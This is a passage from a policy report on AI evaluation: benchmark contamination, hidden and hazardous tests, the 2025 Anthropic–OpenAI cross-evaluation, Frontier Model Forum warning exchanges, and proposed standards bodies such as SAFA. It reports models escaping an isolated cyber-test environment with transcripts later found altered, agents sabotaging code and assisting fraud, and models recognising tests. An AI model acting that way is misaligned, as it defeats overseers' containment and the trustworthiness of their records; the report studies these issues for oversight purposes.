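| Secure computing | Either side copying the other's material | Technical difficulty, and errors are harder to find |

Angulo and colleagues argue that a held-out set blocks only one of the five routes they identify, the leaking of questions. It does not block leaked source documents, answers that became public later, familiar patterns, or answers that a model finds during the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently in part by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author did not know about, and keeping the problem secret would not have prevented that.

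Some test makers publish half their questions and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can then see what the test is like, and a large gap in scores between the halves may indicate a leak.

**Marker strings.** In 2022, the makers of the benchmark BIG-bench put a unique string in its files so that AI developers could find and remove any page containing it from their training data. Other benchmarks copied the idea. But the forum post *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string, so some pages containing it must have reached their training data. Those pages may have discussed the benchmark without including any test questions.

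According to a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini, Google looks for the text of the questions instead of the marker. This finds copies that have lost their marker but misses material that quotes no question directly, which a search for the marker can catch. Both methods take little effort, and a developer could use them together.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a test of 68 math problems that no one had solved as of August. There is no answer key to leak, because a computer program checks any proof that a model produces. This works well for mathematics but not for fields such as biology, where checking a new answer may take an experiment. Each problem is also useful for only one generation of models, since a published solution will enter later training data.

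**A third party can run the test.** The non-profit ARC Prize keeps part of its reasoning test private and runs models on it itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with its standard software, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9 percent, at a cost of $19,000, with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A third party that had used only the standard software would have badly underestimated the model. That mistake could be serious on a test of dangerous abilities, so the third party needs the developer's help to bring out the model's full abilities, even though it should not share the questions. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions still pass through them.

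**Secure computing.** Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. A developer could load an encrypted model and an evaluator could load encrypted questions. The chip gives both sides proof of which program is running, and the program releases only the results they agreed on. This would prevent the developer from logging the questions and the evaluator from seeing the unreleased model.

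Both sides still have to trust the chip maker and the program, and large models run across many chips, all of which need protection. A bigger drawback for evaluation science is that researchers can't see the most useful evidence. If the program releases a score but no transcripts, nobody can tell whether the grader marked a correct answer wrong.

### What outsiders can no longer check

FrontierMath shows how long mistakes can last in a hidden test. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems and assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, when Epoch released a corrected version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the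 share of problems with errors at 42 percent. Only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public.

An outside mathematician who suspected errors in FrontierMath could not audit its problems without asking for access, as OpenAI could with SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. Publishing the problems would not have guaranteed an earlier correction, though, since SWE-bench Verified was public for eighteen months before OpenAI announced its findings.

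Correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The faulty version would therefore have been almost as useful to a buyer comparing models. But errors like these might seriously mislead a safety tester. If the answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked as failures and a model looks less capable than it is, which on a test of dangerous abilities would make it look safer.

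A custodian should therefore pay a second group of experts to answer a sample of the questions without seeing the answer key, as the kidney consortium did when it sent its slides to an outside pathologist. It should also let reviewers look at questions that every strong model fails, since those are the most likely to be flawed.

Developers sometimes withhold far more than they need to. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra does not even give the number of items in one internal test of false statements (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Publishing that number would not have helped anyone train on the test.

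Angulo and colleagues had two people code 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5 percent fully reported what they had done about leaked questions, and none dealt with all five routes. The coders often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short form to each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. Because "unknown" is more useful to a reader than a blank, a consortium could require this form for its own tests.

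### Tests that could teach someone to do harm

Some tests of biological, chemical or cyber ability would be dangerous to publish even without the risk of contamination. A reader can learn which step of a task is difficult from a well-chosen question about it, and can learn more from the answer key or a transcript of a capable model completing the task. Test developers can publish ordinary questions after retiring a test, but they may have to keep hazardous ones secret indefinitely.

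Test makers generally give different people different levels of access. The public is told what the test measures, how many questions it has and how well experts did. Some test makers also publish screened questions about background knowledge, which stand in for questions about the dangerous details. Vetted researchers may see more under contract, while the full questions and transcripts stay with a few specialists. A shared method for these tests, like one that NIST's chemical and biological task group might write, could be public even if every question stayed secret.

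Governments have to hold some of the test material. Much information about nuclear weapon design is classified in the United States, so a company could not lawfully assemble a complete test on the subject. Government specialists can write the questions, test the model and tell the developer only what it needs to fix. The developer then has to correct a problem without knowing all the details, and everyone else has to trust the government's account.

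There is no settled rule about how much to publish. UK AISI lists the question of what evaluators should share as an open one for government testers, because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that some auditors examine the most sensitive information on a company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, and the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. Currently, developers mostly negotiate access case by case, and outsiders rarely see the terms.

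Because even summaries can be risky, MLCommons plans to average its weapons results across systems. For hazardous tests, a consortium could also publish only whether a model passed a previously announced threshold, and give the detailed scores to the developer and government testers.

Cyber tests carry a further risk because the model takes actions during the test. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their isolated test environment and into outside systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings for the test, and one incident is little evidence of how often this might happen. But outside investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. A custodian of such a test therefore has to contain the model as well as keep the questions secret, and needs a record of network activity that the model cannot change.

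### Deciding who sees what

In the table below, members are developers that have signed a promise not to train on the material. The custodian is a neutral host that sells no models or, for the most dangerous content, a government.

| Part of the evaluation | Ordinary test | Hazardous test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and number of questions | Public | Public, with topics described broadly |
| Who paid, and who has seen the questions | Public | Public |
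| Number of attempts, types of tools and token budget | Public | Public |
| Human baselines | Public | Public as overall averages |
| Example questions | Public, if the test never scores them | Public only after experts have screened them |
| Grading criteria | Members, then public when the test retires | Custodian, with a general description for members |
| Scored questions and answers | Custodian, then public when the test retires | Custodian, with no automatic release |
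| A developer's own prompts and tools | Custodian | Custodian |
| Transcripts | Custodian and independent reviewers | Custodian and cleared reviewers |
| Results for released models | Public | Threshold result public; details to the developer and government testers |
| Results for unreleased models | Custodian and that developer | Custodian, that developer and government testers |

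## Exchanging results and warnings between frontier developers

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. This is the best documented exchange of evaluation results between frontier developers. Developers also warn each other privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Neither arrangement has produced a data pool like the one behind C-Path's Alzheimer's simulator, although developers hold several kinds of records that might suit such a pool.

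### Two rivals test each other's models

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI otherwise used the Claude models through the public API. It usually ran them in reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem in writing before answering, as o3 and o4-mini do.

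| Area | What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Whether a model keeps a password secret when a user tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | Reasoning models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in more often |
| Invented facts | Factual questions, without web search | Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions; o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
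| Scheming | 13 staged tasks, each run 100 times, that tempt a model to break a rule or lie | Almost no difference between the two companies' models |

On one set of factual questions, o3 and both Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. The companies' models differed mainly in how often they guessed.

Anthropic tested for behaviors including flattery of users, cooperation with misuse and attempts at self-preservation. It judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4, according to VentureBeat, and both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 easier to misuse. Anthropic left out o3-pro because of problems with its testing tools.

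### What went wrong with the tests

OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as exact comparisons, for reasons that matter to anyone planning a shared evaluation. On the jailbreak test, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes accounted for most of the gap. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled tenants without admitting it. The grader passed Sonnet 4 for refusing but failed Opus 4 for explaining how to screen tenants lawfully. It made such mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude's answers.

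OpenAI also developed several of the tests by attacking its own models. Its testers took conversations that had misled particular OpenAI models and repeated them word for word to Claude. They had developed most of the scheming tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. A test built from one model's known weaknesses can easily miss weaknesses in another model.

Differences in request format also complicated the comparison. OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message" that ranks above the user's. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 on a test of how well a maths tutor resists being talked into giving away answers. Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out. That made the comparison fairer, but OpenAI's models were then tested without a protection that real products can use.

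Some models also recognised that they were taking a test, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

A company that tests only its own models would struggle to find some of these faults, and finding them was probably worth more than the scores. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out on 27 August, so the scores already described older models. A grader that mistakes a tactful refusal for compliance will also mis-score newer models. OpenAI also concluded that common testing software would make future exchanges easier.

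The exchange did not depend on friendly relations. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that in the same month, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. But a company cannot plan years of joint testing if a commercial dispute can shut it out, and this is a good argument for a neutral host.

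### No published sequel in 2026

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close to a deal to stress-test each other's models. Neither company seems to have published a second round of results. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also working with Google DeepMind on safety, but companies can cooperate on safety without running tests and publishing the scores.

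Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile expanded their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). An outside evaluator could run the same procedure on several developers' models, which would remove some of the mismatches that affected the 2025 exercise. Huo also reports doubts about the state of the science and about the evaluators' independence.

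### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all six members had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It had spent a year defining the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers. During that year, it arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about some of Anthropic's jailbreak findings and OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

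The agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or corrupted training data that makes a model misbehave |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously in dangerous ways |

The third category comes closest to evaluation results. A developer could use it to tell rivals that its newest model had completed a weapon-making step that earlier models could not. The agreement permits such a message but does not require anyone to send it.

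According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use the information they receive for nine safety and security purposes, including improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards and making training data that closes known safety gaps. These limits matter because a collection of successful attacks also reveals how a rival's model behaves.

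In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing information with developers outside the Forum. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

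Outsiders can check almost none of this. The Forum did not report how many warnings its members had exchanged or describe any fix that resulted, so its statements could be describing a handful of shared jailbreaks or thousands. Felstead noted in late 2025 that very few details of the mechanism were public, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three public updates, including the original announcement. The members fund the Forum, so it has an interest in describing the exchange as a success. It could publish yearly counts of warnings by category, and how long a typical warning took to reach the other members, without helping an attacker.

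The Forum's work on model copying is just as hard to assess. In February 2026, Google and Anthropic each published accounts of outsiders distilling their models, and OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about distillation. In June, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. His written testimony does not describe what Forum members had told one another about distillation. A useful warning might list the signs that a group of accounts is copying a model, so that the group cannot simply move to another developer.

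### Warnings and methods need different treatment

Most of what the Forum says it exchanges is more like a safety alert than a drug development tool. Suppose Anthropic finds that rewording a request as a history question gets past its safeguards, and tells the other five members. If their models have the same weakness, the warning is very valuable until they fix it. Within weeks, attackers may have switched to other methods or the developers may have replaced the models.

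A validated method improves with use. The kidney-injury marker KIM-1 became more convincing when a third laboratory measured it, and a second pathologist's readings showed how far to trust the marker. A grading method for AI answers would likewise benefit each time developers tried it on a new model or language.

Warnings therefore need a fast channel and a small group of recipients, while methods need careful records and outside reviewers. A consortium that handles both should keep the material for warnings separate from the material for evaluation methods. The Forum's rules let members use shared information both to evaluate models and to make training data. Training on a warning is sensible, since everyone should fix the weakness. But if members train their models on a shared set of jailbreaks, they can no longer use that set to measure how well those models resist attacks they have not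 seen. The dual-use datasets could become a lasting evaluation method if the Forum keeps some of the questions out of training.

Developers also publish safety findings without going through an exchange. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four kinds of failure in frontier models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. The team included researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI. A public report reaches developers that don't belong to the Forum, and outsiders can criticise the experiments. However, it also reaches attackers, and a company can choose which findings to publish.

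A planned industry body may limit that choice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would write rules for how developers report safety incidents, though the founders have not decided who would belong.

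### AI records that could serve as control arms

Drug companies pooled data from the control arms of their trials because they had already paid for it, it revealed little about their products, and each company needed more patients than it had. Four kinds of AI records meet at least some of these conditions.

Human baselines are the closest match, because they contain nothing about any company's model. Pooling them also gives a more precise estimate of expert performance. Suppose experts' scores on a biology test have a standard deviation of 15 points. A developer that recruits ten experts can estimate the average score with a standard error of 15 ÷ √10, or about 4.7 points. If four developers each recruit ten experts with similar backgrounds, give them the same test and pool the scores, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points.

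**Grader-agreement data** record how people and an automatic grader marked the same answer. OpenAI's difficulties with Claude show why one company's records are not enough, because a grader checked only on blunt refusals may fail on tactful ones. Each developer could contribute a few hundred answers that its grader and its human reviewers marked differently. These answers reveal little about a product, particularly if they come from older models, but the consortium would have to restrict any that contained dangerous details.

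**Results on retired models** would be more informative, since they could include every question, answer and setting. A rival learns less from a model that its developer no longer sells, just as Eli Lilly had less to lose by sharing data on a drug it had abandoned. But newer models may inherit the retired model's weaknesses, and rivals could use a jailbreak that still works to embarrass the developer. The developer could wait a few months and retest its current model before releasing the records.

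**Null results** include tests that found no dangerous ability and tools that failed to improve a score. Companies have little reason to publish them, and leaving them out distorts the public record. Suppose four developers each run the same test 3,000 times. One sees two failures and publishes, while the others see none and publish nothing. A reader would estimate a failure rate of 2 in 3,000, or 0.067 percent, when the combined rate is 2 in 12,000, or 0.017 percent. Null results are harder to interpret than the other records because a model may have a dangerous ability that the testers failed to draw out. They are worth pooling only with a record of the tools, attempts and computing effort used.

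A consortium could reasonably begin with baselines and grader data, then add retired models once members trusted the host.

### How much pooling would help

Safety testers often look for rare failures, so a test may record none at all. If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is

(1 − p)^3000

If a model's true failure rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is about 5 percent. A developer that sees no failures in that many trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. For any large number of trials n, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

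If four developers each have 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit for the combined set is

3 ÷ 12,000 = 0.025%

Sharing results lowers the maximum number of failures consistent with the evidence from about 1,000 to about 250 per million similar requests, without any developer running extra trials.

But the lower limit applies to each model only if all four have the same failure rate. Suppose three of them never fail and the fourth fails 0.1 percent of the time. There is still about a 5 percent chance that none of the 12,000 trials fails. The pooled result limits the average of the four rates, which here is 0.025 percent, but the fourth developer's customers are using a model that fails four times as often. Unless the developers have good evidence that their models are alike, each knows no more about its own model than it did before pooling.

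The tests have to be alike too. If one developer's requests are much easier to refuse than the others', its 3,000 clean trials add little. Repeated trials can also make a dataset look larger than it is. A model that never schemed in OpenAI's 13 tasks would have 1,300 clean runs, which suggests a failure rate of at most about 0.23 percent on those tasks. But if a model always behaves the same way on a given task, the runs amount to only 13 independent trials, and the failure rate across other tasks of the same kind could be as high as 21 percent.

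Data from patients on a placebo are easier to combine than results from different AI models, because the patients have the same disease and, unlike models, are not redesigned between trials. Patients do differ, but C-Path's Alzheimer's coalition could use data from thousands of them to estimate the effects of age, initial severity and the placebo itself.

AI developers deliberately change their models every few months, often to remove failures that an earlier test found. They have no agreed list of traits that predict how often a model will fail, and each has only one or two current models, too few to estimate the effects of such traits. There is also no standard way to correct results for models that behave differently when they notice a test.

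Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by pooling several companies' tests of one model. If four developers each drew 3,000 different requests from a common pool and ran them on the same version of o3, with the same settings and grader, they could validly combine the results and claim the 0.025 percent limit for that model. The 2025 exercise was a step in this direction because both companies tested the same OpenAI models, but they used different tests.

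Felstead suggests that developers could build models together for safety evaluation, so the common model need not belong to any one of them. They could give it a known flaw, such as a habit of lying about one subject, and see which companies' tests detected it. The model would serve the same purpose as gentamicin in the kidney studies, where the laboratories already knew that the drug was harmful and wanted to find out which markers would reveal the harm.

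## Finding an authority that will rely on shared tools

Drug companies gave data to C-Path's consortia largely because the FDA and the EMA, which decide what those companies may sell, were willing to use the results. AI developers have no close equivalent to these regulators. The US government held back several new models in 2026 without first saying what evidence would satisfy it, and the government institutes with the most testing experience cannot block a release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to fill part of the gap with their own standards body.

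### What drug regulators supplied

Companies were slow to adopt even a useful shared tool when no decision depended on it. The FDA eventually had to require the common format for trial data. No company has to use the kidney markers or the Alzheimer's simulator, but regulators influenced both projects by telling the companies which evidence was missing while there was still time to produce it. The agencies were partly working out their own standards at the same time. Today an applicant sends the FDA a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence, and the agency rules on each.

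The agencies also had scientists with the expertise to challenge the companies' analyses. These scientists could check the number of false alarms in the kidney data and run the Alzheimer's simulator themselves. An authority without such staff would have to accept the companies' claims unchecked or reject the tools out of caution.

Finally, the regulators issued decisions that any company could cite. Each member could therefore use them in its own applications, although its rivals could too.

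A regulator isn't always necessary. SEMATECH had none, and chip makers joined MLPerf because their customers wanted speeds they could compare. But a customer who buys a slow chip bears the loss, while one who buys a capable chatbot loses little if a stranger uses the same chatbot to make a weapon. Buyers may therefore insist on shared tests of accuracy or speed, but someone probably has to insist on tests of dangerous capabilities on the public's behalf.

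### CAISI can test models but not stop them

CAISI is the obvious American candidate. Since the autumn its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards.

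The agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. This access, which few outsiders get, lets testers see capabilities that safeguards would otherwise hide.

CAISI already uses shared tests. When it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, it ran 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies. It is also writing down its methods. A draft on measuring uplift (how much an AI system improves what a person can do) is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. A developer that follows the final version will have a more credible result, but CAISI cannot grant it any permission in return.

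Other parts of the government have used much stronger powers. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, and the company negotiated for two and a half weeks, without established rules, to get them released, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The policy group ARI says that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is promoting its own plan for federal rules, but the Axios account supports this claim.

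A shared evaluation might have shortened those negotiations if the government had named one in advance. Developers learned that the government could stop a model, but they didn't learn which result would have cleared it. In June, Trump signed an order telling several agencies to create a classified benchmarking process, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Secrecy may be sensible for questions about cyberattacks, but a developer cannot prepare evidence for a standard it has not seen. The agencies could keep the questions secret and still publish the test's purpose and threshold.

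CAISI would need adequate staff as well as a formal role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore delay a developer without giving anyone better evidence. The institute adds that government testing could be faster than creating a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

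### The UK institute offers expertise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has less power than CAISI's parent department, but it perhaps has the best claim to have built tools that others use. Outside groups already run tests with its Inspect software. AISI says it has also published a playbook covering the rest of its testing system, with links to open-source code, so that other evaluators can copy all or part of it.

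It relies on developers' cooperation for access to their models. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the two institutes have tested models together since. When two governments accept the same method, the arrangement closely resembles the joint FDA and EMA review that gave the kidney markers their regulatory standing, except that neither institute's findings decide whether a company may sell a product.

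The British institute does not want that role at present. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to establish good practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute could still help a consortium, because an outside expert who tells developers that their grader is unreliable is useful even without the power to punish them, as the second pathologist was in the kidney project. But an institute without that power gives developers less reason to hand over results they would prefer to keep.

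### The European Commission has the legal power

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving an AI regulator the FDA's powers. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers to start on 2 August 2026.

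Unlike a drug company, an AI developer does not need approval before it starts selling. The Commission has to act afterwards. By then, customers may already depend on the model, and if the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy.

Developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to running state-of-the-art evaluations and, in many cases, to bringing in independent evaluators. But the code doesn't specify any benchmark that would be sufficient, and signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow it and produce results that can't be compared.

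The code has nonetheless become a common reference. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies and presents the code's guidance alongside those policies.

The Act also provides for something like qualification. If European standards bodies write a formal standard for these evaluations and the EU adopts it, a provider that meets the standard will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A consortium could supply the method for such a standard, and its members would then have a result to cite. Until the EU adopts one, a developer can't be sure that a shared evaluation will satisfy the Commission.

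### Private auditors need someone to demand the audit

An auditor can refuse to endorse a developer's safety claims, but the developer can usually release the model anyway or look for a more agreeable auditor. In finance, auditors matter because the law makes listed companies file audited accounts. AI auditors would need similar backing from a law, an insurer or a large customer.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law of that kind, under which each frontier developer would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Shared tests would also help, because a lenient evaluator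 has less room to please a client if it must run the same procedure as everyone else and publish the settings.

Auditors also need access to material that developers guard. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that more technical access produces better audits but increases the chance of a leak. It adds that in-house auditors reduce the security risk but raise more doubts about independence than outsiders do.

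The White House has endorsed auditing without making it compulsory. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment on 29 September 2026 that includes independent audits and internal controls. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump told reporters the companies were "going to be policing each other".

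### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026 by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American standards body to test the most capable models. Benchmark scores would determine which models counted as "frontier-class", and developers would voluntarily submit those models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

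The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, among others, and look for signs of deception in AI agents. It would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret. Hassabis expected most of its funding to come from industry, because good staff and large-scale testing are expensive.

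The model for this was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, but the law requires most firms that trade for the public to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its rules, and it can fine or expel members.

Hassabis's rivals agreed on outside testing but not on who should have final authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the day it opened. Altman wanted a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

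#### Why the government dropped out

The White House was already divided over testing. In May it had cancelled an order on AI reviews. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, Trump's adviser David Sacks feared that voluntary reviews might become mandatory, even after officials rewrote the draft order to forbid mandatory licensing.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, within three days of Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. 李 adds that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI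 to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

The three companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

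| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Securities and Exchange Commission | Federal | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that trade for the public | Voluntary testing first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Main work | Writes rules and inspects firms | Writes and runs tests | Writes standards, certifies auditors and may run tests |
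| Penalty | Fines and expulsion | Eventually, no US release | Not set out |

#### What it would do

The planners want SAFA to support outside testing before release, set qualifications for auditors, and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also turn developers' earlier safety promises into specific practices. For example, a promise to test "thoroughly" whether a model helps with biological weapons could become a requirement to make a minimum number of attempts with particular tools. Requirements like this are close to what a consortium for evaluation science would want to produce.

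The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted to add to the tests it already runs, but they had not settled how to divide the work. If SAFA wrote a test, ran it and declared it adequate, nobody outside SAFA would have checked the test. That is a good argument for having one body build a test and another judge it, as C-Path and the FDA did.

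The working group had discussed candidates for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Some of the people under consideration had not heard from the companies. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but as of early December they do not appear to have announced a launch.

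#### The case for it

SAFA could begin work while Washington remains divided. It could pay for specialists and computing power that CAISI may struggle to afford, and revise a test in months. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that independent standard-setting and auditing would be better than a regulator under White House control. The events of June lend some support to that argument. Developers might reasonably trust a published test more than a negotiation with officials who can change their demands.

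SAFA could still be useful if industry funded it. Drug companies pay fees that cover much of the cost of the FDA's reviews, but Congress authorises those fees, and a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't hire another agency to approve its drug for American patients. SAFA would need a similar restraint on its funders, such as fixed contributions that members could not withdraw after a bad result.

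#### The charge that it would entrench its founders

Before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with all three founders but is also one of the twelve companies on METR's list, so it is not simply trying to avoid safety commitments.

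Large developers have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification. Hassabis would spare small companies by exempting models below the frontier, but serious challengers would still face the full cost just as they began to threaten the founders. The founders would also influence where the threshold lies. Hassabis told Axios that being a frontier developer would carry prestige, and customers might well treat a certificate as a reason to buy.

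Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA could include them once their models crossed its threshold. They would avoid the cost of assessment but may also be unable to shape the rules. Their exclusion would also leave a gap in safety, since Hassabis himself warned that within 18 months open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

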